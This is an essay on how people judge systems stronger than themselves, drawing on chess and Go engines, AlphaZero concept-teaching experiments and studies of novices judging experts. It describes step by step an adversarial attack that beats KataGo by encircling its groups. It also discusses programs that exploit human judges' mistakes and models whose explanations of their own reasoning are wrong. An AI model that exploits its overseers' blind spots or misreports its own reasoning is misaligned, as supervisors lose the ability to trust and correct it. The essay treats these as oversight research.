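In the most direct test so far, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

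Like Leela, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, and the researchers used both:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a gap of 75 points means that the stronger player should score about 61%. The disagreements point to things that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rated lower, and recorded the network's internal state after each move.
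3. They looked for a list of weights v that gives the preferred line a higher score than the other lines at every step, so that v·z⁺ > v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal states in the two lines. If the plan is to avoid something, the preferred line must score lower instead. Among the lists that work, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most of the weights to zero.

Suppose the internal state had only three values, which were 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 9 in a weaker one. A weight of 1 on the first value and 0 on the others would separate the lines. Each list of weights is a candidate concept. The researchers find more positions that illustrate it by checking where the same weights separate good lines from weaker ones.

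Many of the candidate concepts were useless or already known, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

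To test for novelty, the researchers compared the network's internal states during AlphaZero's own games and during games between grandmasters. In one late layer, the states from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions of each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always worked better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter is based on what grandmasters play, as AlphaZero's network represents it, so an idea that players know but rarely get to use could be counted as new.

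### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

In one example position, most players would keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow but is the only way to keep its advantage. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, provoked a pawn move to h6, and then retreated to e3. AlphaZero's later queen sacrifice works only because the pawn is on h6, though the detour seems to achieve little at first.

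| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

For the fourth grandmaster, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles (44%) rather than 7 of 15.

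All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because whole-number changes with this mix of gains and losses give one of at least 0.3. The average gain is still above zero by this measure, but by far fewer standard errors than the paper suggests.

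The study also had no human control group. It compared the network student with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. The players may just have learned to look for strange quiet moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities but think the first is less likely for top players, who look for unusual ideas all the time.

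A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Grandmasters therefore got no credit for finding an equally good alternative, but they could get credit by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose without understanding why. This matters for oversight because someone who can predict what a system will do may still be unable to judge whether it is right.

The filters limit what we can conclude from the result about AlphaZero's concepts in general. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. Many of the discarded candidates were probably noise or applied to a single position, but the filters would also have discarded any real concept too complicated to learn this way.

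Even the concepts that passed look more like unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas than like xeno-representations. Players knew most of the elements, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, from other situations. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero combines them more freely and gives less weight to the value of its pieces. But the researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. After the lessons, four of the strongest players in the world still chose a different move from AlphaZero's in more than half of the puzzles.

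### What Go players learned

Go provides a much larger sample, though not from a designed experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became freely available the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

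Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move that made a game unlike any previous one was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the program's recommendations. The players had apparently learned something they could apply to new positions.

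A comparison over time can't prove that the programs caused the change, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests they did. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Some of the change may still come from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that players copy the program's solutions and pass them on.

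The Go results have the same weakness as the chess puzzles, in that a program decides what counts as a good move. People also remain far weaker than the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken at face value, those ratings mean the best human player would beat AlphaGo Zero in about one game in 1,600.

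### Models as teachers of their own concepts

AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters what it would play. A language model can also answer questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this to help people learn concepts that models have. The model would keep track of what a person understands and introduce ideas slightly beyond that. In the paper's imagined example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it designs puzzles to teach that player a new concept called "super_chess_37".

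A new concept may also need a new word. Kim and colleagues point to neologism learning, a method that adds a word to a model's vocabulary to stand for a concept such as the model's own notion of a good answer. People could then use the word when talking to the model and gradually work out what it means.

Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples and report no teaching experiment. They expect such experiments to be difficult because the learner's replies shape each lesson, so no two lessons are alike. They say the approach depends on a cooperative model, and that direct inspection may be better in high-stakes cases where a model might deceive people. Researchers could combine the two by questioning a model while changing its internal state, so that its explanations have to fit what the researchers can see.

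A supervisor who learns this way depends on the system being supervised. In chess, new puzzles can be used to test whether the lesson improved the learner's predictions. Without such a test, a clear and convincing lesson may teach something other than what the model does. For example, a pupil could learn to add from Claude's account of carrying the 1 but would be wrong about how Claude itself adds.

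## The record of chess and Go players judging stronger machines

In chess and Go, people have been judging machines stronger than themselves for almost fifty years. At first the machines were stronger only in a few simple endings, and later in the whole game. This history works like an unplanned experiment, because game results or complete solutions later showed who had been right.

### Perfect play without reasons

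The database behind the king move to e6 is called an endgame tablebase. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built an early one for king and queen against king and rook. Players knew that the queen wins, and most thought it was easy. Walter Browne, the US champion, accepted a challenge to prove it against Thompson's chess computer Belle, which defended by looking up its moves in the tablebase.

ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) dates the challenge to 1978. A first-hand recollection in ChessBase's *How God plays chess* places the failures of Browne and other top players in the early 1980s. The earlier date is more likely for Browne's two games, because Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* cites a 1979 magazine report on them.

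Haworth compared each of Browne's moves with the table. Both games began from positions where perfect play wins within 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. In the first game he had wasted 20 by move 33, so he could no longer force a win in time, but he reportedly realised this only around move 45. The game was a draw. He studied before playing a second game, in which he wasted exactly 19 moves and won on move 50.

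Belle could have made winning harder for Browne. When several moves would delay defeat equally long, it apparently chose between them at random. Haworth modelled Browne as a player who picks better moves more often than worse ones, and worked out which of Belle's options would have troubled such a player most. In the second game, Belle had a real choice four times and picked the best option once. The better choices would have gained Belle only about 0.3 of a move, but Browne had no moves to spare, so they might have kept him from winning.

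*Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) tested this idea on people. Jansen studied the mistakes people make in this ending and built a program that chose moves to exploit them. His subjects made larger errors on average against it than against a standard database program. So perfect play isn't necessarily the hardest for people to deal with, and a system with a good model of its judges' mistakes could be harder.

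The tables also overturned some old human judgments. In 1851, Kling and Horwitz published a defensive position that they thought would let a lone knight hold out against two bishops. EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* reported that Thompson's computation had refuted their claim. The bishops can need up to 66 moves to win the knight, so in 1988 the world chess federation, FIDE, allowed 75 moves for this ending and a few others. It restored the 50-move limit for all of them in 1992.

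With more pieces, the wins became much longer. ChessBase lists a seven-piece position that takes 517 moves to reach a clearly won ending, and another with a forced mate in 549 moves. People expected more than 1,000 moves with eight pieces, but the longest win found in the pawnless eight-piece endings was 584 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves of the 262-move win no better than somebody who learned the game yesterday.

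Players accept these verdicts anyway. A separate program can check that every entry in a table agrees with the entries one move away, and different teams have computed the same endings with different software. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced the 517-move win in 2006. When volunteers completed a new set of seven-piece tables in 2018, Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* gave the same length for the longest defence, 1,034 half-moves or 517 moves.

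### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, saw these tables as a warning. He described programs by how much they store and how much they calculate. A tablebase stores a vast number of answers and calculates almost nothing. The public eight-piece tables, which cover only some positions, take up 63 tebibytes according to Lichess' *Op1*. A fast search program stores little and examines millions of positions for each move. People can remember only a limited number of patterns and calculate only a few lines at a time. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can follow, and he wanted programs to keep their knowledge inside it, in a form that people could read and check.

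He worried more about control rooms than about chess. In a 1983 report for the European Commission, he and the chess master Danny Kopec argued that the same mismatch is dangerous there. One of their cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Michie's circle used chess endings to test what keeps a program's reasoning inside the window that people can follow. Ross Quinlan wrote a program that learned decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests, for an ending with rook against knight. The trees were correct and fast, but chess experts could not understand them. In Edinburgh, Alen Shapiro then had an expert split another ending into named sub-problems and let the computer learn a small tree for each. People could read these trees, but the method took an expert's time. Like decomposition, it also required a problem that splits into parts a person can name.

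In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its performance improves with data, and the strong standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong standard if the people it teaches then do better than people who studied only the data. The study in which four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts did not include that last comparison.

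### Two moves by Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997. Two of its moves became famous because of what people read into them.

On move 44 of the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that, according to one of the machine's designers, a glitch stopped it from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. Kasparov took this for a deeper strategy. The team fixed the bug before the second game.

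In that second game, Deep Blue passed up a tempting attack with its queen and made quiet moves that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov thought this play was too subtle for a machine and suspected that a person had intervened. He asked for the computer's logs, but IBM released them only after retiring Deep Blue.

Later accounts mixed up the two stories. Finley, writing for Wired in 2012, quoted a grandmaster's praise for the refined move that had raised suspicion, then said a bug had caused it. TIME made the same connection. Finley's source was Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, for which Silver interviewed the designer Murray Campbell. But Silver's story is about the rook move in the first game, and the team fixed that bug before the second game, so it can't explain the later move.

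The evidence for the various claims is uneven:

- The bug itself is well sourced, because it comes from someone who built the machine.
- What Kasparov made of the rook move is less certain, and the idea that it decided the match is speculation.
- Kasparov's suspicion about the second game is beyond doubt, since he voiced it in public.
- Nobody has produced evidence that a person interfered, and quiet moves of that kind are routine for modern engines.

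If the usual account is right, Kasparov took a random move for a deep one and a calculated move for a human one. Both times he inferred how the machine worked from a single surprising move. He had little else to go on. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch, describes the IBM team's preparations as secret. The designers could have told him more. They had built Deep Blue to evaluate a position by summing about 8,000 features, and its project manager, C. J. Tan, said in IBM's *Deep Blue* that "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster".

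Garry Kasparov's most damaging mistake in his 1997 match against Deep Blue was resigning the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. The usual explanation is that he trusted the machine's play and assumed it had left him no draw.

### From readable terms to a neural network

A chess engine scores a position in pawns, so +1.00 means White's advantage is worth about one pawn. Until 2020, Stockfish, the strongest free engine, calculated such scores from terms that its programmers had written and named, such as material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns. A player could print the value of each term for any position. In a made-up example, an extra pawn might count +1.00, a rook on an open file +0.25 and an exposed king −0.60, for a total of +0.65.

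Even then, the score on the screen was the sum for the position at the end of the best line Stockfish had found, not the position on the board. A sceptical player could step through that line and read the terms at the end, but could not repeat the search that had rejected millions of other lines.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network whose only inputs are the positions of the pieces. It has about ten million weights, none of which has a name like "king safety". The first networks learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching with its older, readable evaluation terms. The developers measured a gain of more than 80 Elo points, enough to score about 61% against the old version.

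For a while Stockfish kept the hand-written terms for lopsided positions, where their speed mattered more than their accuracy. The developers removed them in July 2023, when they made up roughly a quarter of the program's code and added only about 2 Elo points. The developers reported gains of up to 50 Elo points for Stockfish 16 over version 15, and up to 46 for Stockfish 17 over version 16. These gains were measured in games between engines, and they came from other changes to the program as well as improvements to the network.

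The meaning of "one pawn" changed as well. When programmers wrote the evaluation terms by hand, they measured everything else in pawns. A network's raw output has no such unit. Since December 2022, Stockfish has scaled it so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning when the engine plays itself at a fixed speed, with nearly all the other games ending in draws. Anyone can test that prediction by running games, but it doesn't apply to human play, and an amateur with a +1.00 position may well lose.

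Engines also evaluate the same position differently. Mackenzie describes a game in which Belle, playing Black, rated its position 0.17 pawns ahead after its tenth move. The modern engine Fritz 17 put White ahead by 0.53 pawns, and Stockfish put White ahead by 0.20.

### How players came to trust scores they could not derive

Losing the readable terms hardly affected most players, because their trust had always come from easier checks. A grandmaster who had worked with Kasparov recalls, in an excerpt published by Chess Tigers, that he first used engines mostly to catch blunders. The programs were still quite weak, but they found simple tricks that he and even Kasparov had missed. He didn't need to trust the engine, because once it showed a refutation, he could see for himself that it worked.

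Strategic advice is harder to check, since an engine may prefer a quiet move for reasons that take 30 moves to appear. Players can test the advice by playing the move they prefer against the engine and seeing whether their position gets much worse. If it does, they take back a few moves and try something else. After enough attempts, they often understand the engine's choice in their own terms, and if not, they at least know that their own ideas fail.

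Playing on also exposes errors in an engine's score. In a fortress, the side with less material has a defense the other side can't break through. An engine may show a large advantage for a hundred moves, but experienced players learn that a score that never grows probably means a draw. Engines can also underrate a winning position. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position that a strong engine, running at full speed, scored as only slightly better for Black, although tablebases show that Black wins.

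A player can also check an engine's evaluation against a second engine's. This is most useful when the two engines were built differently, which has become less common. Stockfish's developers now train its networks partly on positions from Leela Chess Zero, so the two may share mistakes.

Match results showed that chess programs had become stronger than the best human players. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to it by 4 to 2 in 2006. Since then, few people have thought it worthwhile to play a top engine on equal terms. Players learned from these results how far to trust a tool that is not designed to mislead them. Experiments with lying advisers in chess games test a harder case.

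### What people add to the machine

If a person can judge a stronger machine's moves well enough to improve on them, the two together should beat the machine alone. A freestyle chess tournament held by the website Playchess in 2005 tested this directly. Players could use any computers and any human help they liked. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were American amateurs with US ratings of only 1685 and 1398. They ran several engines on three computers and, in the final, beat a team that included a grandmaster. Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of its day, had already been knocked out.

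Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process can beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs knew which engine to trust in which kind of position and looked longer where the engines disagreed, rather than overruling them with their own chess knowledge. Judging engines this way is a skill that doesn't require playing as well as the engines do.

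But one tournament is little evidence, and the engines of 2005 had obvious weaknesses that humans could compensate for. As those weaknesses disappeared, the human's contribution became hard to detect. Correspondence chess is the best place to look for it today, because the international federation allows players to use engines and they have days to think about each move. Players have drawn roughly nine in ten games in recent world championship finals. The few wins go mostly to players who steer the game towards positions that engines handle badly, or who take advantage of an opponent's mistake.

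So many draws show only that the human's contribution is now too small to win many games, not that the human adds nothing. If chess is a draw with good play and every engine is good enough to hold the draw, even an excellent human partner has almost no way to show what they add.

Correspondence chess players also let computers settle some results. Since 2014 they have been able to claim a win or a draw from a six-piece tablebase, and since 2020 from a seven-piece one. A player can therefore win without making or understanding any of the remaining moves, and the 50-move limit doesn't apply to these claims.

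### Move 37 and the encircled groups

AlphaGo won its 2016 match against Lee Sedol by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players normally avoid such a move at that stage because it gives the opponent too much territory along the edge. Professional commentators found the move strange, and one broadcaster thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, was also puzzled at first but then called it beautiful.

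AlphaGo's win refuted the view that the move was a blunder, but it didn't show that the move was the best one, since AlphaGo might have won with others. The program's estimate of how likely a person was to choose the move is more useful. Its network, first trained on human games, put the chance at about 1 in 10,000, and a supervisor could use such a number to flag decisions that need a closer look.

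AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was a less reliable signal. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move 78. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo made a mistake in reply, on move 79, but that its estimate did not reflect this until around move 87. Anyone relying on the estimate would have learned of the mistake about eight moves late.

For several years afterwards, the best Go programs seemed to have no weakness that a person could exploit. In 2022 a group of researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave searched for one by training a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest free Go program. They let the attacking program consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train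 KataGo. It was otherwise weak enough for ordinary amateurs to beat.

Its winning plan goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
2. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while playing elsewhere on the board.
3. KataGo treats the ring as safe, although it is running out of the empty neighbouring points that stones need to stay on the board.
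4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

A reasonably good human player would see the danger in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned the plan. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The same plan also beat other leading programs.

Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. The researchers trained another version against a series of new attackers, and built a third program around a transformer in case the usual type of network was the cause. All three defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the same encirclement.

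The professionals who had studied these programs for years had learned to assume that when the program and a person disagree about whether a group is safe, the program is right. That rule works in nearly every ordinary game, but in these positions it would have led them to dismiss the correct human judgement.

### Cheap, final and repeated verdicts

Chess and Go players could correct their opinions of machines because games produce clear results, which most oversight lacks. A game takes very few resources to run. The rules decide the result, so a program cannot win by sounding convincing. Anyone can also play from the same position, on either side, as often as they like.

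Detecting a small difference in skill requires many known outcomes. Suppose that six games in ten between two engines end in a draw. A tester then needs about 30 games to detect an advantage of 80 Elo points at two standard errors, but nearly 50,000 to detect an advantage of 2 points. Stockfish's developers can run that many because volunteers lend them computers. A hospital that wanted to compare two diagnostic systems as finely would need tens of thousands of patients whose true diagnoses were known, and some diagnoses take years to confirm. An assessment of whether a new AI model is safe to release may have only one outcome to check against, and that outcome may come too late to use.

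Even a large number of game results gives information only about the positions that players reach. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, each with a correct result, but it still misjudged encircled groups because nothing in those games rewarded either side for creating them. The attacking program found the flaw by playing a huge number of games, and it could lose the early ones without consequence.

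## Studies of novices judging experts

Patients, jurors and managers often have to judge people who know far more than they do, usually without the quick, final results that chess players get. Asking the expert to explain doesn't always help, because much expertise is tacit knowledge, which experts can't fully put into words. If people can supervise human experts anyway, the same methods might work on an AI system that reasons in unfamiliar ways.

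### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Chess masters think of good moves sooner than weaker players, though they don't examine more moves. To find out why, Chase and Simon (*Perception in Chess*, 1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory.

| Positions | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
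|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24 to 26 pieces | about 16 pieces right | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame, 12 to 15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Nine new positions from a puzzle book | 81% right | 49% | 33% |

When the researchers placed the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. Later experiments found that strong players usually keep a small advantage on random boards. Still, most of the master's advantage comes from knowing what real positions look like.

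Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. Short-term memory holds about five chunks, so a player who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of about four. The players put pieces back in quick bursts, and a pause of two seconds or more seemed to mark the start of a new chunk. *Expert Chess Memory* later confirmed the two-second boundary, although the masters in that study used much larger chunks.

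By one estimate, a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Chase and Simon described the result as "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" that replaces slow deduction, and doubted that players could observe it in themselves. In this respect a master is similar to a network with a bag of heuristics. But other people can usually understand a master's idea once somebody explains it, while AlphaZero's ideas were harder to teach, even to grandmasters.

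### Sorting problems by how they look

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving any.

Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on a slope or rotating disks. The PhD students sorted by physical law, so a pile labelled "conservation of energy" could contain problems that looked nothing alike. They also took longer, averaging 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

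For a second study, the researchers wrote problems that looked as if they required one physical law but actually required another. Two problems mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum, and a student who had taken one mechanics course filed both under energy. A professor sorted all but one of the 20 problems as the researchers had. These results describe individual people, so they illustrate the difference between novices and experts but don't measure it. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that surface similarity misleads experts too, and that novices can sometimes use principles.

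A supervisor faces the same sorting problem when deciding whether a new task resembles those an AI system has already done well. Two requests for a seat-booking program may look alike, even though only one of the programs must handle two customers trying to buy the same seat at once. A novice could easily miss that difference.

An expert's categories may not fit the system either. Llama-3-8B did much better on multiplication written as code than on multiplication written as word problems, although a mathematician would see both as the same problem.

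### Reasons people give for their own judgements

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, volunteers took electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Some were given a good reason for repeating it, while others were told only that the experimenter was curious. The second group learned better in the next round and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were mild. But they didn't report significantly less pain.

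In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and came to agree with what they had written. When researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

In the best-known case, described in *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one, and nobody mentioned position.

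Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explaining a judgement often name a plausible cause rather than observe their own reasoning, and that these explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that many readers have drawn too much from the stockings study because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to report. The effect of position also appears only across many shoppers, so no single shopper could have noticed it.

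Claude's claim to have carried the 1 looks like the same kind of mistake. But invented reasons probably do less harm between people. The listener is applying a theory of human minds to a human mind, so a plausible reason often predicts fairly well what the speaker will do next. Claude's account of its addition didn't predict its behavior in this way.

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and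 the researchers turned them into a training programme. This worked because people could learn to see the cues. Interviewing an AI system would be less useful if its cues were ones that people couldn't learn to recognise.

### Arguments a novice cannot follow

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

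A novice usually can't check many of the claims in an expert's argument, but can still watch how experts respond to objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice judges the expert from the performance. He is wary of quick and smooth delivery, which a well-coached witness can have without knowing much.

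Language models write fluently about almost everything, so their fluency is hardly evidence that they are right. Having an answer to every objection is better evidence, but it would lead a novice to pick the wrong side when the honest debater faces an obfuscated argument.

### When ten systems agree

Agreement seems like the easiest evidence for a novice to use. Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose a system X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its acceptance is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a judge who starts at even odds should move to 80%. If a second system Y also accepts the claim, the odds change by a further factor of

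P(Y accepts | X accepts, claim true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, claim false).

If Y has the same accuracy and judges independently, this factor is also 4, and the judge should be 94% sure. If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true. In both cases, Y's agreement is no further evidence that the claim is true.

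Systems that share training data probably fall in between. The middle column below shows an invented case in which the systems all give the same answer on half of the questions because they learned it from the same data. That answer is as accurate as X's judgement alone. On the other half, the systems answer independently. The judge can't tell which half a question belongs to.

| Systems that all accept the claim | Independent systems | Same answer on half the questions | Exact copies |
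|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82% | 80% |

In the middle column, agreement among ten systems is less convincing than agreement between two. Ten independent systems would all accept a true claim only about 11% of the time, so when all ten accept a claim, they most likely share an answer.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human experts answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. The study gives some evidence that models agree with one another more than experts do. But the models also wrote longer answers, which gave them more chances to overlap, and agreement on correct points is harmless. The result therefore doesn't measure how often the models share errors.

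Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The cancellation in the formula is still correct wherever the two probabilities are equal. Researchers can test whether they are equal for AI systems by asking several systems thousands of questions with known answers and counting how often they are wrong on the same questions. The test would be hard to run on ten surgeons, and even with AI systems it wouldn't measure shared errors on questions nobody can answer yet.

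### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, because examiners pass a candidate who has mastered what they consider fundamental. An exam tests only a small sample of skills. This is enough for people because someone who passes usually has the ordinary abilities it leaves out. A model could pass a medical exam but lack an ability so common among doctors that no examiner thought to test it.

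*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which uses news reporting as its first test case, finds no credible independent system for judging AI on the questions it covers. It says that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework" and that regulators rarely have the expertise to write good tests. It proposes encoding human experts' standards in AI judges. On news answers, these judges matched the experts' consensus about source quality and neutrality. This lets expert judgement cover far more answers, but it doesn't help with work that the experts couldn't judge themselves.

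Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs as an example of how interests can affect experts. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs.

An AI model earns no consulting fees, but its developer may profit from its answer, for instance when the model assesses the safety of the developer's next product. A novice can easily discover this conflict of interest. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is worse, because agreement within the field then hides it. Training on human approval could produce such a bias in models from many developers.

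Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A novice who knows no astronomy can tell that an astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must know something, because lucky guesses are unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work.

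This suits AI systems, because a supervisor can run one on many old cases. If it makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases that it hasn't seen, its error rate on such cases is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

A track record is a guide to the next case only if that case is of the same kind, and the undergraduates sorting physics problems show how easily novices misjudge that. KataGo had an excellent record at Go but lost when an opponent surrounded its groups in an unusual way. The system also has to stay the same, and a developer may replace a model within months, whereas a surgeon builds up a record over decades.

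Goldman adds that proven expertise can also be a reason to trust the people an expert trained, because they probably learned the same methods. That inference is weak for a model trained on experts' writing, since it may not use their methods.

Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little chance of settling an expert dispute themselves, and also doubts that they have a reliable way to reach a better justified judgement. Novices judging AI systems at least have a practical advantage, since they can order new tests. For example, they can have the systems diagnose another thousand patients, which a juror can't ask of two expert witnesses.

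### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but largely agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because weak evidence can make people very confident if it all points the same way.

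An observer can check both conditions without understanding the intuition. The table applies them to AI systems. Kahneman and Klein discuss human judgement in chess, medicine and the stock market, and the other two rows extend their reasoning.

| Unexplained judgement | Are there stable cues? | What feedback did the system get? | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Yes | The result of every game | Far, in positions like those it has played |
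| A tumour diagnosis | Mostly | Biopsy results, if the developers used them | Fairly far, for similar patients and scanners |
| Next year's share price | Hardly any | Clear but mostly noise | Very little |
| An essay answer trained on ratings | Yes, for what raters like | Approval | Far for approval, unknown for truth |
| The safety of a new kind of AI model | Unknown | Almost none | Very little |

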